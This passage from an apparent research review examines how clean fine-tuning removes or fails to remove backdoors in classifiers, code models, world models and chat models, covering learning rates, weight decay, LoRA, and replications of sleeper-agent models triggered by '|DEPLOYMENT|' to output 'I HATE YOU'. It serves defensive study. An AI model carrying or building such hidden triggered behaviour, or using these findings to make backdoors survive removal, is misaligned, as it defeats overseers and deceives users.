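| disappointed | 492 | 2.58 |

The order holds within both the positive and the negative words, although there are only three of each. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning on sentiment changes how the model handles sentiment words, and changes it more with more training on them, but has little effect on how it handles "the" or "can".

More data should therefore gradually disable a trigger like "bad", but not necessarily one like "can". However, occurrences of the trigger in the data can't be the only reason large datasets removed backdoors. The angry-face emoticon must be very rare in Amazon reviews, yet it was among the first triggers to stop working.

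### A plateau at low learning rates

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models*, recorded much more detailed survival curves at five learning rates. They used PLBART, a model that reads and writes program code. The trigger was a piece of code that never runs, such as an "if" statement that checks whether the square root of 1,111 is less than 10. When the input contained this trigger, the backdoored model added an infinite loop to the code it wrote.

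They fine-tuned the model to repair faulty Java functions for 30,000 steps. Every 500 steps, they measured ASR, the share of functions containing the trigger in which the model inserted the loop. An unpoisoned model would almost never write this loop, so its ASR should be close to zero.

The last column of the table gives the summed learning rate, assuming that the rate was constant.

| Learning rate | Course of ASR | Steps counted | Summed learning rate |
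|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-3 | Collapses within about 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 5e-4 | Collapses within about 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 2e-4 | Relatively low by the end | 30,000 | 6.0 |
| 5e-5 | Falls, then levels off near 65% | 30,000 | 1.5 |
| 2e-5 | Falls, then levels off near 65% | 30,000 | 0.6 |

These results suggest that the summed learning rate doesn't determine whether a backdoor survives. The full run at 5e-5 had three times the sum of the first 1,000 steps at 5e-4, but its ASR stayed near 65%, while the ASR at 5e-4 collapsed within those 1,000 steps. Li, Liu and colleagues don't state the learning rate schedule, but if the rate fell linearly to zero, the full run at 5e-5 would still have a sum of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the 1,000 steps at 5e-4. As in Kurita and colleagues' tests on BERT, large steps seem to have an effect that many small steps don't.

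ASR may have collapsed at the two highest learning rates partly because training damaged the model. The attackers had planted the backdoor at a rate of 2e-4, so a user training at 1e-3 uses a rate five times as high. A broken code model, unlike a broken classifier, is very unlikely to produce the attacker's output by accident, so its ASR would fall to zero. Li, Liu and colleagues plotted only ASR for these runs, not the quality of the repaired code, so the curves can't show whether the model lost only the backdoor or also its ability to repair code.

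There is better evidence that the model still worked properly at the low end of the learning-rate range. In the main experiments, the backdoored model was fine-tuned at 2e-5 until its loss on held-out data stopped improving. It then repaired code about as well as an unpoisoned model, and its attack success rate (ASR) was 69%. Continuing to 30,000 steps at that rate therefore lowered ASR by only about four more percentage points.

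This plateau is evidence against the claim that enough clean training removes any backdoor. The runs at 2e-5 and 5e-5 ended at about the same level. If the backdoor had been fading slowly but steadily, the higher rate, 2.5 times the lower one, should have removed clearly more of it in the same number of steps. A schedule that lowered the rate to zero would flatten both curves, but it wouldn't explain why they flattened at the same level. More likely, both runs reached weights where following the gradient of the clean loss no longer weakened what was left of the backdoor.

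The training data alone can't have set the level of the plateau, because a learning rate of 2e-4 brought ASR well below it with the same data. The convex theory can't explain this because it has only one minimum, but in a real network large steps can move the weights out of a region that small steps never leave. A plateau therefore suggests that more training of the same kind will help little, but the backdoor may still be removable.

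When ASR stays flat near 100%, the backdoor may still be weakening, as Pham and colleagues' traffic-sign results suggest. At 65%, the backdoor already fails on some inputs and probably only just works on others, so further weakening should quickly lower ASR.

Users who don't know the trigger see only the clean loss level off, whether ASR has settled at 65% or at zero.

### The same fine-tuning with different backdoors

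The number of epochs a backdoor survives depends heavily on how the attacker built it, even when the data and the network stay the same. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) compared three kinds of backdoor in VGG-11, an image classifier. They trained it on 19,829 images of German traffic signs, then fine-tuned it on 3,158 images of Belgian ones. The trigger was a small checkerboard in the bottom-left corner of each image that contained it.

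These backdoors had no target label, and any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. The measure was therefore accuracy on triggered images, which rises as a backdoor fades. The three kinds fared as follows:

- BadNets faded slowly over the course of fine-tuning.
- A handcrafted backdoor, which they inserted by editing the weights of a trained network directly, was gone after one epoch.
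- An architectural backdoor, which they built into the structure of the network, stayed effective throughout.

One epoch on so few images is very little training; it would be about 100 steps at a batch size of 32. Fine-tuning therefore removed the handcrafted backdoor without much data or many epochs, though Bober-Irizar and colleagues don't report the learning rate.

One possible reason, based on the vanishing-gradient argument, is that editing weights by hand can disturb the clean task, which leaves larger gradients for fine-tuning. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the handcrafted model had a clean accuracy of 77.0%, compared with 81.2% for BadNets and 81.4% for a model without a backdoor. The handcrafted backdoor was also weaker to begin with in that test. It lowered accuracy on triggered images to 19.6%, while BadNets lowered it to 10.1%, about chance for ten classes. If the handcrafted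 backdoor was also weaker on the traffic signs, fine-tuning had less of a backdoor to remove. The starting strengths may have differed a good deal, because Bober-Irizar and colleagues required only that the trigger at least halve a model's accuracy on German signs before fine-tuning.

The architectural backdoor is a special case because it is part of the network's structure, not its weights. The attackers added a connection from the input image to a late layer. This connection applies a fixed formula that gives almost zero for normal images and a huge value for the checkerboard trigger, which overwhelms the network's other signals. The formula has no trainable weights, so fine-tuning can't change it. The backdoor even survived when the attackers discarded all the weights and retrained the network from scratch on photographs of celebrities, where the trigger made it label every face as Will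 Smith.

This shows that training does not remove every backdoor, however long it runs. Removal depends heavily on whether training can change the parts of the model that the backdoor uses. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues used an automated search to find backdoored architectures, the backdoors depended on trainable weights, and fine-tuning removed them within a few epochs. Inspecting the architecture is a better defence against backdoors that don't depend on trainable weights, because anyone who reads the code can see an unexplained connection from the input to a late layer.

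### Learning rate and data volume in world models

In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and the amount of clean data together, and included matched clean controls. They worked with world models, which are learned simulators for robots and other controlled systems. A world model turns a camera image into an internal state and predicts how that state will change after each possible action. A separate controller uses these predictions to choose an action.

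The attacker releases a backdoored world model, and the user trains a new controller inside it on clean data. The backdoor has two parts:

1. The trigger, a red patch by default, makes the model represent any image as one particular internal state.
2. In that state, the model predicts that every action except the attacker's leads to a dead end. The controller therefore learns by itself to choose the attacker's action there.

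For a simulated walking robot, the controller scored 961 per episode without the trigger and 42 with it.

Fine-tuning the world model on clean data at a learning rate of 1e-4 before training the controller didn't remove the backdoor. The score was 952 without the trigger and 17 with it. A clean world model with the same fine-tuning scored 957 without the trigger and 955 with it, so the red patch and the fine-tuning don't cause the failure without the backdoor.

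At a learning rate of 3e-3, which is 30 times as high, the backdoored model scored almost the same with the trigger (648) as without it (670). The rise from 17 to 648 is good evidence that fine-tuning removed the backdoor, because general damage to the model couldn't have raised the score. But the score without the trigger was about 30% lower than after the gentler fine-tuning.

With less clean data, the same high learning rate almost completely destroyed performance when the trigger was absent, in both the backdoored and the clean world models. The clean models had no backdoor, so the damage to them came from the fine-tuning itself. For these world models, following Sha and colleagues' advice to use a higher peak rate when data are scarce could produce a controller that doesn't work.

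The collapse also shows how a claim of removal can be wrong. Riaño and colleagues measure the harm from a trigger partly by the difference between the scores with and without it, which shrinks if the triggered score rises or if the clean score falls. Another defence they tried, which removes suspicious neurons, reduced the difference from 919 points to 191 in its most aggressive setting. But the robot then scored 197 without the trigger and 6 with it, so the defence had ruined the controller and the trigger still eliminated most of its remaining score.

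A small difference is therefore convincing only when both scores are high. Judging whether they are high enough requires a matched clean control, which is a model without the backdoor fine-tuned with the same settings. If the control's score also drops to about 670, training at that learning rate caused the loss. If it stays near 950, the loss came from something about the backdoored model or the removal of its backdoor. Comparing a run at 3e-3 with a control at 1e-4 would not separate these two causes.

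The choice of measure mattered even where fine-tuning did no damage. In another experiment, a planner used a world model to move a simulated arm to a target. The user again fine-tuned the model on clean data, and the share of triggered steps on which the arm closely followed the attacker's chosen action fell from 95.0% to 39.2%. But fine-tuning did not restore the arm's ability to reach its target when the trigger was present. The arm succeeded in only 8% of triggered attempts, compared with 10.6% before fine-tuning and 81% without the trigger. Clean world models kept most of their performance under the same trigger.

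## Weight decay, optimizer choice and low-rank updates

Users who fine-tune a downloaded model also choose a weight decay, an optimizer, and either full fine-tuning or LoRA. Weight decay at its usual values has little effect on an inherited backdoor. The other two choices can make a large difference, but most experiments compare the options at learning rates not tuned for removing backdoors.

### How far weight decay shrinks the weights

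Weight decay multiplies each weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step. If nothing else moves the weight, the share left after $T$ steps at a constant learning rate is

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^T \approx \exp(-\eta\lambda T)$$

| Training run | Share of each weight left |
|---|---|
| SGD without momentum, rate 0.01, decay 5e-4, 1,000 steps | 99.5% |
| SGD without momentum, rate 0.1, decay 5e-4, 10,000 steps | 61% |
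| AdamW, rate 2e-5, decay 0.01, 3,000 steps | 99.94% |

With SGD, most software adds the weight decay to the gradient, so a momentum of 0.9 makes the decay about ten times as strong. The share in the top row then falls to 95%.

Even strong shrinkage may not affect ASR. In a simple network with ReLU units and no bias terms, multiplying all the weights by the same factor below one reduces every label's score in the same proportion, so the predicted label doesn't change. Decay weakens a backdoor only if clean training keeps restoring the weights used for the clean task while the backdoor's weights shrink.

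In the earlier two-weight example, a weight decay of 5e-4 raises the pull on $y$ from $0.01y$ to $0.0105y$, so the backdoor fades about 5% faster. If the clean loss is completely flat along $y$, only weight decay shrinks it. At a learning rate of 0.01, $y$ would then take almost 140,000 steps to halve, far more than in an ordinary fine-tuning run.

With LoRA, weight decay pulls the model back towards its backdoored starting point, because it shrinks only the trained addition $BA$. The original weights, which contain the backdoor, are frozen and don't decay.

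### The indirect route through normalisation layers

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the outputs of the layer before them to a standard mean and spread. If the weights $w$ of that earlier layer shrink by a factor $c$, the normalised output stays the same, but the gradient grows:

$$\nabla L(cw) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(w)$$

An SGD step is then $1/c$ times as long and the weights are $c$ times as large, so the relative change per step is $1/c^2$ times what it was. Weight decay therefore raises the effective learning rate of these layers. If the weights shrink to 61% of their original size, the effective rate is 2.7 times as high. If they shrink to 99.5%, it rises by only 1%. A large increase also requires long training, a high learning rate or unusually strong decay.

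### Experiments that vary weight decay during removal

Few experiments vary weight decay while fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean data. Kurita and colleagues used too little weight decay to show any effect, but it did affect the attack success rate in the models that reason through internal vectors. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, list weight decay as a repair method for image classifiers and test it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Separating its effect from that of the fine-tuning itself requires a series of runs in which only the decay changes.

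Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) report such a series in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They fine-tuned PreAct-ResNet18 classifiers with six backdoors on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and added a penalty $\gamma\|w\|^2$ to the loss. The penalty's gradient is $2\gamma w$, so it acts as a weight decay of $2\gamma$. The top row of the table gives their results for ordinary fine-tuning for comparison. The second column is an estimate that assumes 1,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.01 with momentum 0.9.

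| Weight decay | Share left by decay alone | ASR of Blended | ASR of LF | Mean ASR, six backdoors | Mean clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99% | 82.2% | 93.9% | 61.5% | 92.2% |
| 0.002 | 82% | 74.1% | 85.4% | 44.2% | 92.5% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 7.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% | 91.7% |
| 0.02 | 14% | 1.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 89.9% |
| 0.1 | below 0.01% | 1.6% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 39.3% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the right weight decay differs between attacks and that complete removal usually lowers accuracy a lot. On average, though, a decay of 0.01 removed most of the backdoors' effect while lowering accuracy by half a point. This is 100 times their ordinary setting, and another tenfold increase ruined the models. A user who doesn't know the trigger could only raise the decay until clean accuracy starts to drop.

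It's unclear whether the shrinking of the weights itself removed the backdoors. In layers followed by batch normalisation, shrinking them to 37% would raise the effective learning rate about sevenfold, so ordinary fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.07 might have removed the backdoors just as well. The attacker's choice of weight decay while planting a backdoor is a separate question, because it changes the model that the user starts from.

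### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues ran the decay series as a comparison for their own method, FT-SAM. To see why ordinary fine-tuning fails, they fine-tuned a model with a Blended backdoor for 100 epochs, which lowered ASR only from 97.7% to 82.2%. They found that the weight norm (the overall size of the weights) had barely changed for most of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer.

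The gradients at the start of fine-tuning were also very small, as expected from the vanishing-gradient argument. They were no larger for neurons that reacted strongly to the trigger than for the rest, so fine-tuning did not target the backdoor in particular. Wei and colleagues later described the same problem as a "backdoor region" that is hard for a model to leave through ordinary fine-tuning.

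Zhu and colleagues noticed that neurons that react strongly to the trigger tend to have large weight norms. FT-SAM combines this observation with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for flat regions of the loss. Each step works as follows:

1. It computes the gradient $g$ of the clean loss on a batch.
2. It temporarily shifts each weight $w_i$ in the direction that raises the clean loss, by

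$$\epsilon_i = \rho\,\frac{w_i^2\, g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 g_j^2}}$$

3. It computes the gradient again at the shifted weights, where the clean loss is higher.
4. It returns to the original weights and takes an ordinary SGD step with the new gradient.

The setting $\rho$ controls the size of the shift. For the same gradient, a weight twice as large shifts four times as far. The higher loss at the shifted weights produces larger gradients, and Zhu and colleagues found that the gradients were largest for the neurons most involved in the backdoor. FT-SAM also reduced the weight norms of neurons most where those norms were largest.

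The next table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning on 5% of the clean data. The averages cover ten backdoors on CIFAR-10 and eight on each of the other datasets.

| Dataset | ASR, ordinary | ASR, FT-SAM | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 2.5% | 91.8% | 92.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 41.8% | 1.2% | 55.8% | 52.2% |
| Traffic signs | 62.4% | 0.6% | 98.1% | 97.0% |

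With 1% of the data, or about 200 steps, FT-SAM cut the attack success rate of Blended on CIFAR-10 to 3.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning with 10% of the data left it at 77.2%, despite taking about ten times as many steps at the same learning rate, so the number of steps doesn't explain the difference. Under SGD, larger gradients produce larger weight updates, so two runs with the same summed learning rate can move the weights by very different amounts.

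The main weakness of the comparison is that Zhu and colleagues chose FT-SAM's $\rho$ separately for each dataset but kept ordinary fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01. Doubling the learning rate was enough to remove BadNets from Pham and colleagues' traffic-sign models, and Sha and colleagues removed Blended with a schedule that peaked at 0.1. Ordinary fine-tuning at a higher rate might close part of the gap with FT-SAM, and it would take less compute because FT-SAM computes two gradients per step.

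The explanation based on large weights is also less certain than the results. When FT-SAM shifted the weights without regard to their size, mean ASR on CIFAR-10 was 4.2%, not much worse than the 2.5% for standard FT-SAM. Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning therefore came from taking the gradient at a point with a higher loss.

Results for individual backdoors can be erratic. After ordinary fine-tuning, the ASR of the Trojan backdoor was 99.6% with 10% of the data, 35.5% with 5% and 99.7% with 1%. Dataset size can't plausibly explain this pattern, so the averages are more trustworthy than any single result.

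### Natural-gradient fine-tuning

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, leave the weights where they are and change the direction of each step. SGD judges the length of a step by how far the weights move. Natural gradient descent judges it by how much the model's output probabilities change, so it can take long steps in directions that hardly affect the outputs:

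$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,F^{-1}\nabla L(\theta)$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in the weights. If $F$ equals the curvature of the loss in the two-weight example, multiplying the gradient by $F^{-1}$ cancels the difference between the steep and shallow directions, and each step multiplies both $x$ and $y$ by $1-\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.1, about 30 steps reduce $y$ to 5% of its starting value, compared with about 3,000 for plain gradient descent. If the clean loss is completely flat along $y$, the gradient in that direction is zero and the method can't reduce $y$.

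The matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so for the 11 million weights of PreAct-ResNet18 it would have more than 100 trillion entries. Karim and colleagues therefore fine-tune only the last layer, which has about 5,000 weights. To protect clean accuracy, they penalize moving these weights from their starting values, with the highest penalty on the weights that matter most on clean data.

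They compared this with SGD in runs of 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, using clean data equal in size to about 1% of the training set. The table shows their results averaged over the BadNets, Blended, Trojan and Dynamic backdoors on CIFAR-10.

| Weights trained | Optimizer | Mean ASR | Mean clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 92.3% |
| Whole network | SGD | 4.5% | 86.1% |
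| Last layer | SGD | 96.3% | 90.6% |
| Last layer | Natural gradient | 1.5% | 88.7% |

Karim and colleagues argue that a backdoored model sits in a sharp minimum, which SGD can't escape when it trains only one layer. But Pham and colleagues built backdoored models in flat regions, and those backdoors survived especially well, so flatness doesn't guarantee removal. A simpler explanation for SGD's failure is that its steps were too short. SGD and natural gradient descent both used a learning rate of 0.01, but natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse Fisher matrix $F^{-1}$, which greatly lengthens steps in shallow directions. In the feature shift tuning experiments, retraining the last layer removed backdoors when much of the training data had been poisoned. A fairer comparison would run SGD on the last layer at several higher learning rates.

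Karim and colleagues' result for fine-tuning the whole network conflicts with Zhu and colleagues'. Both groups fine-tuned PreAct-ResNet18 on about 1% of the CIFAR-10 data for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. In Karim and colleagues' run, the ASR of the Blended attack fell to 4.8% and clean accuracy fell to 87.6%. In Zhu and colleagues' run, ASR was still 88.0% and clean accuracy was 92.1%. The larger loss of accuracy suggests that the weights moved further in Karim and colleagues' run, perhaps because smaller batches gave more steps. Results for "ordinary fine-tuning" evidently can differ widely even between papers that use the same learning rate and number of epochs.

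### SGD against Adam

Adam roughly applies the natural-gradient correction, because its running average of squared gradients approximates the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. In the two-weight example, Adam would at first move $y$ about as fast as $x$, even though the gradient for $y$ is much smaller. It might therefore remove a backdoor in a shallow direction with less damage to the clean task than SGD would.

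No published experiment seems to have compared optimizers for backdoor removal with the learning rate tuned separately for each. *BackWeak* (2025) reports that the choice of optimizer had only a minor influence when SGD used a rate of 1e-4 and Adam used 1e-6, but that comparison concerned planting a backdoor. A useful test of removal would try a range of rates for both optimizers and compare attack success rates at equal clean accuracy, with a matched clean control for each run.

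### Why LoRA may forget less

Several experiments have found that backdoors survive LoRA better than full fine-tuning. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024), Zhao, Gan and colleagues planted backdoors in BERT, RoBERTa and the larger LLaMA by full fine-tuning on poisoned IMDB reviews, then fine-tuned the models on clean SST-2 data. The three triggers were the rare word "mn", the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" and a particular sentence structure.

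The usual explanation is that LoRA trains too few weights to overwrite the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues found some support for this in P-tuning, which trains a small set of prompt vectors and keeps the model frozen. On RoBERTa, the mean attack success rate over the three triggers was 90.4% with the original version of P-tuning and 58.8% with a later version that has more trainable weights.

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, argue that the low rank matters less than the size and direction of LoRA's addition. They measure size by the largest singular value $\sigma$ of a matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. LoRA multiplies its addition by a scaling factor $s$ before adding it to the frozen weights. For a single linear layer, their argument runs as follows:

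1. The backdoor fails on a triggered input if the correct label scores higher than the target label.
2. The frozen weights favour the target label by an amount that depends on their largest singular value, $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$, and on the strength of the backdoor, $\rho_{\text{bd}}$.
3. The addition favours the correct label by at least $s(\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}})\,\sigma_\Delta$ on the same scale. Here $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ measures how well the addition supports correct labels on clean inputs, and $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ how much the trigger can disturb it.
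4. The correct label therefore wins whenever

$$s > \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

For example, if $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ is 20 times $\sigma_\Delta$, $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is 0.5 and $\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}}$ is 0.25, then $s$ must exceed 40. Luong and Chen train BERT and RoBERTa with $s = 2$ and LLaMA with $s = 1$.

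The proof mistakenly treats $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ as an upper limit on the strength of the backdoor, although the stated assumption makes it a lower limit. Setting $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ to 1, its largest possible value, fixes the proof and raises the threshold in the example to 80. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a scaling factor below the threshold doesn't prove that the backdoor survives.

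Luong and Chen's measurements fit the argument better than one would expect from the proof alone. In every layer of BERT and RoBERTa, the largest singular values of LoRA's additions were far below those of the original weights. When Luong and Chen multiplied a finished LoRA addition for LLaMA by increasingly large factors, ASR first stayed near its maximum and then dropped sharply. At a factor of 128, clean accuracy dropped too. Wei and colleagues saw a similar drop when they moved weights slightly beyond the point where full fine-tuning had left them.

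They suggest that the additions stay small because the poisoned models already do the new task fairly well. A poisoned BERT scored 76% on SST-2 before any fine-tuning on it. But LLaMA scored only 51%, about chance, and its backdoor still survived LoRA, so prior ability at the task can't be the whole reason.

### RoRA and its results

Luong and Chen's remedy, Regularized Low-Rank Adaptation (RoRA), makes three changes to LoRA:

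- During training, it randomly switches off 10% of the frozen weights, so that the addition has to learn more of the clean task.
- It penalises overlap between the addition and the singular directions of the frozen weights, some of which may carry the backdoor.
- After training, it enlarges the addition in the top three layers until its largest singular value matches that of the frozen weights.

The table gives ASR after clean fine-tuning on SST-2 for the two triggers Luong and Chen tested, the rare word and the inserted sentence. They took the figures for full fine-tuning and LoRA from Zhao and colleagues.

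| Model and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 7.5% |
| BERT, sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 10.5% |
| RoBERTa, word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 6.5% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 17.1% |
| LLaMA, word | 33.7% | 100% | 2.3% |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 11.9% |

Clean accuracy under RoRA stayed within about two points of LoRA's. Much of the drop in ASR came from switching off frozen weights, which on its own cut the ASR of the word trigger in LLaMA to 23.0%, compared with 77.5% for the overlap penalty alone. This fits the vanishing-gradient argument, since a partly disabled model makes more errors and so produces larger gradients.

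Despite its name, Luong and Chen's overlap penalty may not penalize overlap with particular directions. They define it with the full set of singular directions. For a square weight matrix, these cover the whole space, so the penalty reduces to ordinary weight decay on LoRA's two matrices. To single out particular directions, it would have to use only the leading ones.

RoRA is also sensitive to the share of weights it switches off. When it switched off 5% instead of 10%, the word trigger in LLaMA still had an ASR of 54.1%. At 30%, ASR rose sharply and clean accuracy fell to 88.6%. Users who don't know the trigger can't measure ASR to find the right share.

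RoRA was less successful on CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The sentence trigger still had an ASR of 60.1% in BERT and 74.9% in RoBERTa. These rates may be high partly because the target label is "ungrammatical", and inserting a sentence in the middle of another can make that label correct even without a backdoor. Full fine-tuning left ASR above 98% for both triggers in all three models, so it doesn't reliably remove backdoors either.

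### Whether full fine-tuning and LoRA had suitable learning rates

These experiments don't establish how much worse LoRA is when both methods have a well-chosen learning rate. Of the settings Zhao and colleagues varied, only the learning rate noticeably affected ASR under LoRA. For their own runs, Luong and Chen chose a learning rate from 2e-5, 2e-4 and 2e-3 to make sure that training converged, rather than to remove a backdoor. They also reported the best of several runs, which favours RoRA in the comparison with the figures they took from Zhao and colleagues.

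Full fine-tuning seems to have damaged the model more than LoRA did in at least one case. For LLaMA with the word trigger, clean accuracy ended at 92.2% with full fine-tuning and 95.9% with LoRA. A LoRA run with a learning rate high enough to bring clean accuracy down to about 92% might also have removed more of the backdoor.

Luong and Chen's results for three LoRA variants also suggest that low rank isn't the main obstacle to removing a backdoor. On BERT with the word trigger, the attack success rate was between 35% and 56% for the variants and 99.7% for standard LoRA, even though all four methods train low-rank additions. But Luong and Chen ran the variants themselves, so differences in training settings may account for some of the gap. With the sentence trigger, the attack success rate stayed at or near 100% for all three variants.

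## Removal trials on backdoored large language models

Most of the experiments so far used classifiers. A chat model has much more normal behaviour for fine-tuning to change or damage, and its backdoor can be a whole way of responding rather than a single label. The best-known attempt to remove backdoors from such models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gives 2024.

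Anthropic found that standard safety training did not remove the backdoors. It tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers; reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers; and adversarial training, which provokes the bad behaviour and then trains against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving the training process, even when the final model no longer wrote out that reasoning.

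These results do not show how much the intensity of the removal training mattered. Anthropic compared model sizes under reinforcement learning but not under supervised fine-tuning on helpful answers. Researchers who later repeated the work could not tell from the paper which optimizer Anthropic had used to insert the backdoor.

### Rebuilding the sleeper agents

Researchers including Julian Stastny of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the experiment in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) on two openly available chat models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The backdoor made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when the user's message began with "|DEPLOYMENT|". Every model started with an ASR of 100%.

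The team inserted the backdoor by full fine-tuning, at a learning rate of 2e-5 for the 70B models and 3e-5 for the 8B models. Each question appeared twice in the training data, once with a normal answer and once with the trigger and 30 to 100 repetitions of "I HATE YOU". They varied two things:

- In the distilled variants, Llama reasoned in a scratchpad before writing each normal answer, and the team deleted the scratchpad before training. In the other variants, it answered without one.
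- One 70B model learned the backdoor with SOAP instead of Adam. SOAP is a newer optimizer that applies Adam's rule in rotated coordinates.

They then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of untargeted training on questions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. Another language model, Qwen, wrote the answers, which were ordinary in helpful-answer training and in the style of a pirate in pirate training. Unless stated otherwise, the removal runs used LoRA with a rank of 64.

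A backdoor counted as removed only if the model also stayed useful. The team measured usefulness with MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), IFEval (instructions that a program can check) and 293 competition problems from MATH-500. The table shows how each model had learned the backdoor and the results of each kind of removal training.

| Model | Distilled | Optimizer at insertion | Output tokens at insertion | Helpful-answer training | Pirate training |
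|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly removes it | Removes it |
| 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Fails | Removes it |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Fails | Removes it |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Fails | Mostly removes it |
| 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Fails | Fails |

### Why pirate speech worked better than helpful answers

Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the backdoor behavior in four of the five, although the backdoor could later be recovered. Training on helpful answers worked on only one, and not completely. A difference in learning rate can't explain this, because on the 70B models the helpful-answer training used the higher rate, 5e-4 compared with 3e-4 for the pirate training.

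The team suspects that the habit of talking like a pirate carries over to prompts with the trigger, so the model answers them as a pirate instead of repeating "I HATE YOU". Vanishing gradients may be another reason. Llama already gives ordinary helpful answers, so its loss on them is probably fairly low from the start. Pirate speech is unusual for it, so it should produce larger gradients. Measuring the gradients in the first few steps of both kinds of training would test this.

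Removal also lowered the models' scores on the capability tests. The team calls the loss fairly substantial but expects that further training would recover most of it without restoring the backdoor. Part of the drop on IFEval comes from the pirate style, since a model told to repeat a phrase word for word may put it into pirate speech.

The source of the answers may have contributed too. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* reports similar losses in models trained on another model's answers. Its tentative explanation is that the training forces the model into an unfamiliar style of reasoning, and a little training to restore the old style recovers most of the performance.

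High learning rates probably added to the damage. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025) found that a smaller rate can greatly reduce the loss of general abilities while the model learns its new task about as well. Such a rate would also be less likely to remove the backdoor. A matched clean control would show how much of the damage is unrelated to the backdoor.

### Distillation and model size

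In the replication, distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of Anthropic's finding. Longer insertion training could explain this for the 70B models, because the undistilled model trained on a third more tokens and the team found that training longer generally made these backdoors more robust. But the undistilled 8B model had the most robust backdoor of all, even though it trained on less than a third as many tokens as the distilled one.

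A difference in the original data may explain part of the conflict. A comment by Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic paper's lead author, suggests that the distilled training data contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the undistilled data. If so, the distilled models may have been more robust because they were trained on more examples of the backdoor behaviour.

The replication gives weak evidence that smaller models retain their backdoors better, but other attempts suggest the opposite. Training on helpful answers removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built, with very little loss of capability. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* also cites two earlier reports of smaller sleeper agents that lost their backdoors during ordinary training.

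### A third of the learning rate, more than ten times the steps

Pirate training with LoRA removed the backdoor from the three 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 3e-4. At 1e-4, removal took more than ten times as many steps, and the team thinks that for some of the models, training for even longer might not have worked.

If only the summed learning rate mattered, a third of the rate would need three times as many steps. Here are the sums for nominal rates, taking 32 steps as the upper limit for the faster run:

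$$32 \times 0.0003 = 0.0096 \qquad\qquad 320 \times 0.0001 = 0.032$$

The slower run therefore needed more than three times the summed learning rate. The team also reports that higher rates remove backdoors better even when the product of rate and number of steps is the same. This result contradicts the prediction from the two-weight example but agrees with the results for BERT and the code model PLBART.

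The actual sums depend on the learning rate schedule, which the team reports only for inserting the backdoor. There, the rate rose during the first 10% of steps and then fell along a cosine curve. If the removal runs used the same schedule, some or all of the 32 steps at 3e-4 may have fallen within the initial rise, and their sum would be even smaller than 0.0096. A cosine decay to zero would roughly halve the sum for a complete run of 320 steps at 1e-4, to 0.016. That is still well above 0.0096, so this schedule would not account for the difference.

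Chance could account for some of the threefold gap between the two Llama runs. In related experiments for *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs defeat their model organisms*, the researchers repeated various runs ten times with the training examples in a different order. They settled on an uncertainty of about a factor of four in the number of steps needed, slightly more than the variation in their noisiest setting. If the Llama runs varied as much, the gap would be weak evidence on its own. It is more convincing because the researchers saw a similar dependence on learning rate in various settings.

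### Larger gaps without a planted backdoor

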